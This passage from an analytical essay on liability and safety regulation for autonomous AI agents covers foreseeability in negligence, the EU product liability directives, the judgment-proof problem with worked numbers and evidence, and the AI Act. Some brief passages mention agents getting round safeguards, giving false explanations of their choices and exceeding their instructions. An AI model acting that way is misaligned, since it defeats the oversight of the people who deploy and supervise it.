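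The but-for test can also clear every business involved. If twenty businesses' agents reserved the same yeast, and any ten of them would have emptied the cold store, each business can truthfully say that the yeast would have spoiled even without its agent's reservation. In some such cases English courts ask instead whether each breach "materially contributed" to the damage. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by AI, that negligently discharge the same amount of waste into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not use this approach for harm caused by AI. It would help the yeast maker only against businesses that had been negligent.

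Foresight also matters when a defendant argues that somebody else's decision broke the chain of causation. A knife manufacturer isn't generally liable for a stabbing, because the attacker chose to stab. The agent also made a choice, in a sense, when it reserved the yeast. The Taskforce nevertheless considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The Taskforce adds that much will depend on how autonomous the system was and how closely people supervised it, or should have, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

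This exception covers the cases that worry Kovac, but its wording helps the yeast maker somewhat because the Taskforce refers to kinds of *acts*. Spoiling a stranger's yeast would be odd for a purchasing agent, but reserving more than the buyer needs is an old tactic among human buyers.

Finally, the damage must be of a foreseeable kind. The boy burned by paraffin in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* won his case under this rule. Two other cases, both about the same fire, show how much can depend on the evidence. In 1951 furnace oil leaked from a ship, the *Wagon Mound*, into Sydney harbour, where it caught fire and damaged a wharf and some ships. The wharf's owners lost their negligence claim in 1961 because the judges accepted that those in charge of the *Wagon Mound* could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The owners of the damaged ships won five years later because they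 brought different evidence, which persuaded the judges that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire. Claims about agents could likewise succeed or fail depending on which expert testifies and what the developer's test records contain.

Spoiled food is a familiar kind of damage, so the yeast maker has a good chance on this point, but it is less likely to recover all of its lost business. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut a factory's power cable. The factory's owners recovered the value of the damaged metal and their lost profit on it, but not the profit on other metal they could have processed if the power had stayed on. On that precedent, the yeast maker could recover for the spoiled yeast but probably not for the other orders that its website turned away. This limit does not depend on foresight, since anyone can foresee that a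 factory without power will lose money.

### Whether learning systems defeat the test

Several scholars think AI poses a general problem for liability rules that depend on foreseeability. Curtis Karnow, a California judge, argued in 2016 that negligence and strict liability both rest on what people can foresee, so neither will work for truly autonomous machines, whose behaviour nobody can foresee. Omri Rachum-Twaig argued similarly in 2020 that the harder it is to predict how AI-based robots will behave, the less a victim can rely on rules that tie liability to foreseeability. According to Reed and colleagues, Andrew Selbst, writing the same year about people who use AI to help them make decisions, proposed that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the AI is explainable or transparent. For example, a doctor may know that a diagnostic tool is wrong in 2% of cases but be unable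 to tell which cases those are.

Even strict liability depends partly on foresight, as Karnow argues. According to *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), American law holds makers of defective products strictly liable for injuries from foreseeable uses, and people who carry on abnormally dangerous activities strictly liable for foreseeable harms.

Even so, these critics demand more foresight than courts usually do. The court in *Hughes* did not require anyone to have foreseen the exact accident, and a court would not require anyone to have foreseen the warehouse system that moved the yeast. Courts can also fill gaps in the evidence, for example by drawing inferences from missing records. Selbst's argument applies only partly to fully autonomous agents. His doctor has to judge each result and may be blameless for missing a hidden error, but the baker left individual purchases to the agent. A court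 would ask whether it was reasonable for her to let the agent act alone, given that it was likely to make some mistakes.

It is also becoming hard to argue that an agent's unexpected behaviour was unforeseeable. The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", and CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that the draft used "autonomous" to capture an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning and limited user control. After the break-ins of July 2026, a developer would struggle to persuade a court that it had never imagined an agent exceeding its instructions.

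This reply goes too far if it is enough to foresee that *something* would go wrong. Users would then be liable for practically everything their agents did, and negligence would in effect become strict liability. The requirement of breach prevents this, because the yeast maker must still identify a precaution that somebody should have taken. But the precaution can be as general as the foreseeable risk. The seller could have limited how many reservations the agent could hold at once, or made it ask before dealing with a company for the first time, without foreseeing that yeast would spoil in a loading bay.

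A hazard that nobody foresaw therefore defeats a negligence claim only if no general precaution that a reasonable person would have taken would have prevented the harm. This gap in liability is smaller than the one Karnow describes, but it may grow as agents become more capable. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce acknowledges that at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable without developing the law further.

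Kovac concedes much of this, since he would keep AI within existing legal categories. He argues against relying on liability because some defendants could not pay the damages they owe, which would be a problem even if the law on foreseeability were perfect.

A California law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability, so the law changes how defendants present their case more than what a victim has to prove. In California, the seller of the purchasing agent couldn't answer the yeast maker's claim by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody would have expected an agent to do such a thing.

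### Two European directives on defective products

European product liability dates from a 1985 directive, a type of EU law that member states must write into national law. Under the 1985 rules, a victim doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can reasonably expect, which courts judge as of the moment the manufacturer put it into circulation. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after that moment. It can also use the "development-risk defence" by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

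Courts have interpreted the development-risk defence narrowly. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to manufacturers, regardless of what the manufacturer or its competitors actually knew. An adviser to the court cited research published only in Chinese in a regional journal in Manchuria as an example of knowledge that a European manufacturer could hardly have been expected to find. An English judge narrowed the defence further in 2001, in a case about patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus but had no test to identify it. The judge held that the defence did not apply once the general risk was known, even though nobody could find the defect in a particular bag.

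The emphasis on the moment of sale suits a product that stays the same, such as a kettle, better than an agent that learns from its work and receives a new model every few months. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the old rules for products that enter the market or first go into service after 8 December 2026. The original text set the date a day later, which left products from 9 December under neither the old directive nor the new one until a correction in May 2026.

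| Issue | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Covers movable goods and electricity; lawyers disagreed about software sold by itself | Covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, but not open-source software supplied outside commercial activity |
| When courts judge safety | When the manufacturer put the product into circulation | When the product left the manufacturer's control, if that was later |
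| Learning after sale | No specific rule | Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product |
| Defects that arise later | Manufacturer can escape liability | No escape if the cause is software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control |
| Proof | Victim proves damage, defect and causal link | Victim proves the same things, but courts can order disclosure and sometimes presume a defect or causal link |
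| Development-risk defence | Available, though countries could exclude it | Still available, with knowledge tested throughout the period of the manufacturer's control |

A manufacturer counts as controlling a product for as long as it can supply updates, which for an online agent may be its whole working life. If researchers discovered the problem a year after launch and the manufacturer could still send out a fix, it can't rely on what it knew at launch.

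European Union lawmakers also wrote in the directive's preamble that if a company builds a product that can develop "unexpected behaviour", it should still be liable when that behaviour hurts someone. They added that a company can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

The development-risk defence is in the directive's articles, which the preamble can help courts interpret but cannot override. A manufacturer might therefore argue that its agent had a dangerous tendency buried in a trained model, where present science could not find it. The defence requires that the defect was undiscoverable, and in most cases this argument confuses the defect with the accident. If the purchasing agent's defect is that it reserves stock without limit, anyone could have discovered it by watching the agent shop for a day. The 2001 decision about infected blood also counts against the manufacturer,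 since the general risk of unexpected behaviour is well known. The defence fits the unsuspected cancer risk of the first X-ray machines much better. But no court has yet applied the new text to an AI agent, and a judge could treat each hidden tendency in a model as a separate defect that science could not yet reveal.

The rules on evidence may matter more than the defence. The tenant above the bakery breathed chlorine after the agent bought the wrong cleaner. If she can present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the seller of the agent to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the seller refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. According to the preamble, she doesn't have to explain the AI's particular characteristics or how they make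 the causal link harder to prove. The seller can contest all of this. She would still have to argue that an agent that buys acid for a shelf next to bleach is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, but she would not have to show that anyone should have predicted the accident.

The yeast maker, however, can't claim under the directive, because it is a company and only natural persons can claim. A sole trader in the same position would fare little better. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, which rules out the yeast, and data used for professional purposes, which rules out the order records. Purely financial loss, such as the missed sales, isn't covered either. The sole trader could recover for damage to a van that was also used for family holidays. The trade publication ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that companies selling agents under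 their own brands are likewise liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. For most of the commercial damage a purchasing agent could do, then, foresight matters as much as it did before, because the victim has to rely on contract or negligence.

In Britain even the tenant might have to rely on negligence. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the old directive into UK law, generally applies to AI only when the AI is part of a physical product. The Law Commission is reviewing whether to extend the Act to software.

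The new rules will take effect at different times across the EU. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith from less than four months before the deadline, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve countries had draft legislation, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress. In early December, five days before the deadline, Austria's government had yet to put a bill before parliament, although a public consultation had ended on 12 November (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A directive places obligations on governments rather than private companies, so where a country is late, a victim will generally have to sue under the old national law.

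Countries also differ on whether manufacturers are liable for defects that nobody could have discovered. Finland will continue to exclude the development-risk defence altogether. Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Other countries can introduce new exceptions, but only for specific categories of product and in the public interest. A government that wanted manufacturers of autonomous agents to pay for undiscoverable defects could try to introduce such an exception.

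### The missing directive on fault

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for victims who sue over carelessness. It would have covered damage caused by an AI system's output or by its failure to produce one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Directive Executive Summary* explains that such claims usually require proof of fault, damage and a causal link, and that AI can make the evidence hard or impossible to gather. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

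The incidents of July 2026 revived the idea. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that in October Brando Benifei, Axel Voss, Kim van Sparrentak and other members of the European Parliament warned of gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. The Act allows companies to be fined, but it doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member who said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," and shows that by 26 October the issue had divided the centrist parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen.

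The comparison is a good argument for strict product liability, which already applies to phone chargers and will soon apply to software. It is a weaker argument for the directive that the Commission withdrew, under which a victim would still have had to prove fault. That directive would at least have been open to businesses, so if the yeast maker could prove that somebody was careless, it could have used the directive to connect that carelessness to what the agent did.

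## Why firms that will not pay for harm take too little care

A victim who wins in court can still go unpaid. Suppose the chlorine from the bakery spreads through the whole building and does $10 million of damage. If the company that sold the agent has assets of only $2 million, the victims can't recover more than that. Economists worry at least as much that the company had less reason to test the agent properly beforehand, because it could never lose more than $2 million. This is the "judgment-proof problem", and Kovac's case against relying on liability depends on it.

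### Limited assets and care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the standard model. J. S. Summers had analysed the effect on care three years earlier. In the model, a firm spends x on care. An accident has probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and causes harm h. Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

x + p(x)h

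Under strict liability, a firm that can afford to pay for the harm faces exactly this sum and chooses the best level. But a firm whose assets y are smaller than h can't lose more than y, so it minimises

x + p(x)y

The smaller y is, the less the firm gains from each dollar it spends on care.

To put invented numbers on this, let h be $10 million and

p(x) = 0.1 · exp(−x/100,000)

Without any care, the chance of an accident is 10%. Spending on care is worthwhile until the last dollar reduces expected harm by one dollar, which happens at x = 100,000 · ln(10), or about $230,000. A firm that has y dollars and can't pay for the harm in full spends only x = 100,000 · ln(y/1,000,000). A firm with $1 million or less spends nothing.

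| Firm's assets | Spending on care | Chance of accident | Cost the firm expects to bear | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | $230,000 | 1% | $330,000 | $330,000 |
| $5 million | $161,000 | 2% | $261,000 | $361,000 |
| $2 million | $69,000 | 5% | $169,000 | $569,000 |
| $1 million | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

The firm with $2 million spends $161,000 less on care than it should, which raises expected harm by $400,000. With this formula, a firm that can pay for only a fifth of the harm is five times as likely to have the accident as one that can pay for all of it.

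Shavell simplifies by assuming that care doesn't use up any of the money that victims could claim, as if the firm paid for it in effort. But testing costs money, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that this changes the firm's calculation. If an accident bankrupts the firm, the victims would have taken whatever it had spent on testing, so in effect they pay part of the cost. This subsidy can even lead a firm with almost enough assets to cover the harm to take too much care. With the numbers above, it makes little difference. The firm with $2 million would spend $71,000 instead of $69,000, and the firm with $1 million would spend about $9,000 instead of nothing.

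It matters more whether care makes accidents less likely or less harmful. A cap on how much an agent can order, for example, limits the damage from a wrong order but doesn't prevent one. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that when care only reduces the harm, a firm chooses either the best level of care or none at all. Suppose the chance of an accident stays at 10%, and spending $230,000 on care reduces the harm from $10 million to $1 million. A firm with $3 million could easily pay $1 million in damages. But taking care would cost it $330,000 on average, made up of $230,000 for the care and $100,000 in average damages. Without care, it has a one-in-ten chance of losing its $3 million, which averages $300,000, so it spends nothing on care.

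Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a firm that takes due care escapes liability. In the original example, a firm with $4 million would spend $139,000 under strict liability but the full $230,000 under negligence. The firm with $2 million would still find it cheaper to be careless. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan object that real courts don't make a negligent firm pay for accidents that would have happened even with due care. Once they include this in the model, the firm with $4 million goes back to spending $139,000. Negligence also helps only if a court can determine what due care would have been, which is hard for a new kind of agent.

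### Too much risky activity

A firm that can't pay for the harm it causes may also take up activities that aren't worth doing even with the best care. In Shavell's model, a firm takes up an activity if the benefit exceeds x + p(x)y, the cost it expects to bear. Suppose the firm with $1 million could earn $200,000 from a new agent service. It launches the service because it expects to bear only $100,000, although the expected harm is $1 million. Even with the best level of care, the service would cost society $330,000, which is more than the $200,000 it would earn, so it wouldn't be worth offering. Shavell's own example is an electricity company that has only $100 million to lose and so builds a nuclear power plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

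With AI agents, the amount of activity includes how many jobs a firm gives them, how many copies it runs and how long it leaves them unsupervised. A firm could test its agent thoroughly and still run far too many copies. Under a negligence rule, even a rich firm may use its agents too much, since it doesn't pay for the accidents that happen despite due care. In the example, it would offer any service that earned more than the $230,000 it spends on care, though the full cost, including those accidents, is $330,000.

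Such a firm is also unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If the firm with $2 million bought cover for the full $10 million, four fifths of its premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear.

### Firms that can pay but expect not to

Kovac also counts solvent firms as judgment-proof if they expect to escape liability. If a court will hold the firm liable with probability q, the firm minimises

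x + q · p(x)h

When q is 0.1, the firm treats a $10 million harm as it would a $1 million liability it was sure to pay. It therefore spends nothing on care, even if it has billions in the bank, and it also launches the $200,000 service.

Harm done by agents might have a low q for several reasons. Victims may not know that an agent was involved, or may be unable to show that anyone should have foreseen what it did. Others lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile, as when pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high and each shopper overpays slightly.

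The mathematics is right, but the problem is not new. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call it the "disappearing defendant" problem, a phrase from the title of Summers's article. It is ordinary under-enforcement, and applies equally to a hit-and-run driver or a factory that dumps waste at night. AI would make the problem worse if q were unusually low for AI agents, which is plausible, but too few cases have reached the courts to estimate q with confidence.

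Using one name for both problems also hides that they need different solutions. If a solvent firm pays for only one accident in ten, courts could multiply the damages by ten, so that the firm faces the full expected harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan describe punitive damages as the typical solution for disappearing defendants. But punitive damages wouldn't deter a firm with $1 million, which can't pay even the original damages. And making a firm hold more money doesn't help if nobody sues it.

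The two problems can also affect care differently. In the example where care made accidents smaller, the firm with $3 million spent nothing on care. A rich firm that expects courts to hold it liable three times in ten would also lose $3 million per accident on average if it took no care. But it would spend about $110,000 on care, because any reduction in the harm lowers its expected payment. If care only makes accidents rarer, the two problems have the same effect, and having both is worse than having only one. The firm with $2 million, which would spend $69,000 if it were always held liable, would spend nothing if it expected to escape liability half the time.

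A more serious difficulty for Kovac is that the model assumes the firm knows p(x) and h. A firm that has never thought about acid leaking next to bleach can't compare the cost of preventing it with the cost of paying for the harm. A rich firm certain to be held liable could overlook the same danger, so limited assets don't explain why anyone missed it.

Weak incentives may explain why nobody looked for a hazard. A firm can hire a chemist, try the agent in a few shops first, monitor what it buys, or block purchases of dangerous products. Even if the firm can't predict the next accident, it can decide whether these precautions are worth the money if it has a rough idea of how often agents cause accidents and how much those accidents cost. A firm that won't have to pay for the harm has less reason to do any of this. The argument that such firms take too little care therefore applies to unforeseen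 hazards too, as long as some general precaution or a better search would have helped. If nothing would have helped, making the firm pay can't improve its care, but it can still compensate the victims and may make firms more reluctant to use agents at all.

### Evidence from oil wells and chemical plants

Studies of other industries, mainly oil drilling and pollution, show that firms behave roughly as Shavell predicted. In 2001 Texas began to require oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage that exceeded their own assets. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this change to measure the effect of being able to avoid liability through bankruptcy. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably after the change. Large drillers' violations hardly moved, as one would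 expect if these firms could already afford to pay for the damage they caused.

Many small drillers also cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Boomhower found that larger firms with better records took over most of the production. Some expensive production, whose cost to society may have exceeded its benefit, stopped.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) examines subsidiaries whose parent companies could pay. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic site. Courts in some parts of the country already protected parents this way, so the study could compare plants there with plants where the protection was new. Over the five years after the ruling, toxic ground pollution from the newly protected plants rose by 5–9% relative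 to the others. These plants did not produce measurably more, but their pollution-cutting changes to production processes fell by 15–17%. The increase in pollution was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, where the parent's protection mattered most.

An effect of 5–9% is real but small compared with the fivefold increase in accidents in the invented example. The ruling changed only one of the reasons a company has to control its pollution.

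Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, studied about 350 firms that went bankrupt. NYU Law's *Better Living Through Bankruptcy* reports that as they approached bankruptcy, their rate of excessive water pollution rose by 50% and their rate of serious violations by 80%. Pollution fell again once they filed for bankruptcy. This fits the theory, since owners of a failing firm have little left to lose. But a failing firm may also lack the cash for pollution control.

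The findings of Ohlrogge's other study are harder to explain by a lack of cash. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that a company's duty to clean up contamination could survive its bankruptcy. Companies that operated only in that court's region then cut their on-site toxic releases by 12–30%. Many of their lenders also added stricter conditions about toxic waste to loans, presumably because lenders now stood to lose more if a borrower polluted.

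Evidence from comparisons between American states is less clear. Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, found that strict liability made pollution releases less frequent and less severe overall, but that smaller firms were associated with more releases in states that had it. Their earlier paper, *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, found that small firms in strict-liability states caused a disproportionate number of spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine. For some other chemicals, including halogenated solvents, strict liability did not help explain the number of spills. A firm's size is also only a rough guide to whether it can pay.

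Companies can also shift risk to a poorer firm. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracked sales of American oil and gas wells. Wells that earn little are often sold, and the buyers are especially likely to be firms with lower revenue. After a sale, wells produce about as much as before but are less likely to be plugged, which leaves a risk of pollution. In the chemical industry, each extra layer of corporate hierarchy is associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. That figure is weaker evidence, because companies in dirtier businesses may have more layers for other reasons.

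All these studies concern well-known hazards, such as leaks from unplugged oil wells. The results are good evidence that firms take less care when they won't have to pay for harm, but they don't show how much less effort such firms put into looking for hazards that nobody has identified.

### Rich developers, small deployers and enormous harms

Limited assets can't explain why a large AI developer would be careless about a $10 million accident. Suppose the stock market values a developer at $1.75 trillion, or 175,000 times the harm. Market value isn't cash, and it could fall sharply after an accident, but the developer could still pay $10 million.

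Kovac has to rely on a low q for such a developer. English law gives him some support, since the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable uses. But a developer can lose business as well as pay damages. If the $10 million accident also cost it $9 million in lost business, the developer would take the best level of care even with q at 0.1. However, customers can only punish a developer if they find out that its agent caused the harm. When that is hard to trace, the developer may escape both the lawsuit and the loss of business.

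The original model fits small deployers much better. A start-up that sells purchasing agents may own little besides its software, and it may face many claims at once because the same fault can affect all its customers. Two hundred accidents like the one in the example would cost $2 billion, more than many established software companies could pay. If AI companies behave like the owners of old oil wells, large developers may leave the riskiest uses of their models to small resellers or thinly funded subsidiaries.

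Some harms are too large for any company to pay for. Akey and Appel list environmental claims of $4.8 billion and $3.6 billion against the industrial companies Lyondell Chemical and Asarco, respectively. Both companies went bankrupt, and the government recovered only a fraction of the money. If an AI developer worth $1.75 trillion had agents that did $17.5 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of it. Once damages exceed everything a company owns, liability gives it no reason to prevent further harm.

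## Where safety regulation assumes a human in control

Kovac relies on safety regulation because it doesn't have to wait for a victim to sue, so it can influence firms that would never pay damages. But regulators mostly tell firms to manage their own risks, which works only if somebody at the firm knows about those risks and can do something about them. When an agent acts without approval, there may be no such person.

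### The regulatory cycle

In Britain and the EU, food businesses must work out how their products could become unsafe, set controls such as a maximum fridge temperature, check the controls, and fix the problem when a check fails. Reed and colleagues found a similar cycle in the four systems they studied: UK financial regulation, data protection, the rules for online platforms, and the EU's AI Act. In each, the firm identifies risks, puts safeguards in place, monitors for failures and corrects them.

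Suppose the bakery's agent finds cheaper sunflower seeds from a packer that also handles peanuts. The baker's labels don't mention peanuts, and a customer with an allergy buys a loaf.

The cycle goes wrong at the start. The baker listed hazards for suppliers she had chosen herself, but the agent may use a new supplier every week. The developer may know that its model tends to overlook small print, but companies in an AI supply chain often keep such knowledge confidential.

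Without that knowledge, devising safeguards is "largely a matter of informed guesswork", according to Reed and colleagues. In July 2026, the UK data protection regulator's guidance on AI covered only systems that predate generative AI, and none of the regulators in the study had gone beyond research papers and consultations on autonomous AI. Firms hesitate to pay for safeguards that may not satisfy the regulator. An agent may also find a way round a safeguard, because its training rewards it for reaching its goal.

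Monitoring is no easier, because someone who checks the order sees only sunflower seeds at a good price. Firms also have a reason not to monitor their agents carefully, since they would collect evidence of their own failures, would then have to act on it, and could no longer plead ignorance.

To correct the fault, the baker needs to know why the agent chose that packer, but the agent's own explanation may be false. Reed and colleagues also argue that a single breach offers little insight into whether an agent will repeat it, which seems too pessimistic. When METR gave an agent the same tasks repeatedly, the agent failed some of them every time, so testing can expose at least some recurring faults. But the baker can't retrain the model, and the company that can retrain it may never hear about the fault.

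Safeguards that limit what the agent can do work better than the other steps. The baker could let it buy only from packers whose allergen statements she has read, without having to predict its behaviour, though she would lose some of the savings she bought the agent for. Reed and colleagues similarly conclude that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions isn't enough, and that firms have to restrict the agent by technical means.

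### Responsibility without control

Regulators can also demand a result and let the firm decide how to achieve it. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, whoever decides why and how to process personal data must comply with the law's principles and be able to prove it. Choosing to use an agent is part of that decision, so the firm can't blame the agent. After its automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, the Dutch tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected that argument.

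UK financial firms must also achieve set outcomes for their customers, and some senior staff are personally responsible for those outcomes. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) at first suggested it was unlikely to accept an AI's autonomy as a defence. Its 2026 Mills Review of AI in retail finance left the question to future reform.

These duties are less strict in practice than they look. Regulators publish guidance and tend to be lenient with firms that follow it, and they find it hard to justify a heavy penalty for an isolated failure. Reed and colleagues think the standard actually applied is "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee. What the firm could have known therefore matters again when the regulator decides on a penalty.

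The rules for online platforms have a different weakness, which is that lawmakers wrote them for services that host what users post. Britain's Online Safety Act covers content that a user generates on a service, uploads to it or shares on it. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, investigated the platform X over illegal AI-generated images, it could examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of users seeing them, but it had no power over the creation of such images by the standalone Grok service. It is also unclear who "generated" a post if a company's publicity agent decides by itself what to publish and prompts the platform's own AI to make it. Parliament would have to change the definition to close this gap. Better foresight about agents wouldn't close it, because everyone involved already knew that illegal images were harmful.

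In finance, a danger can arise even if every firm keeps its own agent under control. Agents built on similar models and data may all sell the same asset at once, without anyone having agreed to it. A firm that examines only its own agent won't foresee this. A parliamentary committee has recommended stress tests designed for AI by the end of 2026.

### Duties for suppliers and supervision in real time

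Reed and colleagues would extend regulation to the companies that supply the AI, for example through contracts. The FCA already requires firms that outsource their computing to ensure that the supplier reports relevant problems, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to its data and premises. These suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. AI suppliers will probably resist promising much about behaviour that they can't predict, and a bakery has far less bargaining power than a bank to get such promises from them.

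The other way is to regulate suppliers directly. The UK Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The company must then assess itself and undergo a review every year, and take part in tests and exercises. In July, Reed and colleagues expected the Treasury to designate major AI providers by the end of 2026. They warn that foreign governments may object, and that an AI company could face contradictory rules from dozens of national regulators.

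They also propose judging an agent's decisions by whether they are at least as good as a human's would be in the same situation. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act already uses such a test, based on a careful and competent driver. The standard is easy to understand, and expert witnesses could apply it. But an agent could meet it on average and still make mistakes that no purchasing clerk would.

Finally, they want supervisors to watch systems while they run, with access to logs and perhaps the authority to suspend an agent. No human could keep up with this, so the supervisors would largely be AI systems, as the Mills Review recommends for the FCA. A supervising AI built on the same model as the agent might share its blind spots. Still, real-time supervision offers a chance of stopping a harm nobody predicted, which an annual report does not.

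Despite their criticism, Reed and colleagues conclude that the basic tools of regulation remain appropriate for autonomous AI. British policy has long rested on a similar belief. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how successive governments left AI to existing regulators, who know their sectors and govern AI where people use it. Four of these regulators set up a forum in 2020 to coordinate their digital work. The government admitted in 2021 that the approach could lead to overlaps and contradictions. Ritchie and colleagues would add a regulator for the development of the most advanced AI and update the law on agents.

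Self-driving cars are the best example so far of safety regulation adapting to autonomous systems. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains that the Automated Vehicles Act makes the manufacturer or software developer, rather than the person inside, criminally responsible for how a car drives itself. Parliament had to pass a statute to do this, though, and cars perform only one task. Nobody can design an equivalent of the driving test for an agent whose tasks are not fixed, such as one that might buy seeds one day and hire staff the next.

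### The EU AI Act's risk classes

The EU's AI Act applies across all sectors. It bans some practices, sets separate rules for general-purpose models, and applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain that a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education, employment or law enforcement. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

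Whether a system counts as high-risk under the Act depends on its intended purpose, not its autonomy. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, a seller can't avoid the classification by putting a human in the loop, and regulators would assess a chain of connected agents as a whole. By the same logic, full autonomy doesn't make a system high-risk. The bakery's purchasing agent isn't intended for any of the listed areas, so the Act's main safety duties wouldn't apply to it, even if it ordered a product that is dangerous to store next to bleach.

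Agents are flexible, so their purpose is hard to define. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its seller consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer isn't enough if the rest of the material suggests otherwise. If the baker adapts her purchasing agent to choose which job applicants to interview, she may become the "provider" of a high-risk system herself, with all the duties of a manufacturer. The seller would have to help her comply, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system this way.

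Many of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the rules were due to apply. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also lists new prohibitions.

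| Rules | What they require | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people, among other bans | Apply |
| General-purpose models | Documentation, and for the most advanced models a search for large-scale risks | Apply; Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency | AI that deals with people must tell them it is AI | Apply since 2 August 2026 |
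| New prohibitions | No AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Apply since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in the eight listed areas | Risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | The same | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

### An agent that chooses whom to interview

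A hiring example illustrates Gardhouse and colleagues' objection to the high-risk rules. An agent that screens job applicants might find that people who answer messages within minutes usually turn up for interviews, and start rejecting everyone who answers slowly, including many people who work night shifts or look after children.

The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", but there is no correct list of people to interview against which to measure the agent's accuracy. The Act also requires robustness, which Gardhouse and colleagues consider the most promising of the performance requirements for agents. But the text of that requirement mostly concerns technical faults, which call for a backup or a fail-safe. This agent has no such fault, because it is pursuing its goal efficiently, though in a way nobody wanted.

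The seller must also manage risks throughout the system's life, which could catch the problem after release. But the duty covers only risks that the seller can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues think this limit excludes harms that emerge from an agent's dealings with the world and that the seller didn't anticipate. Their reading may be too narrow, because the seller could have designed the agent to use only criteria that the employer approved, without foreseeing the trouble with slow replies.

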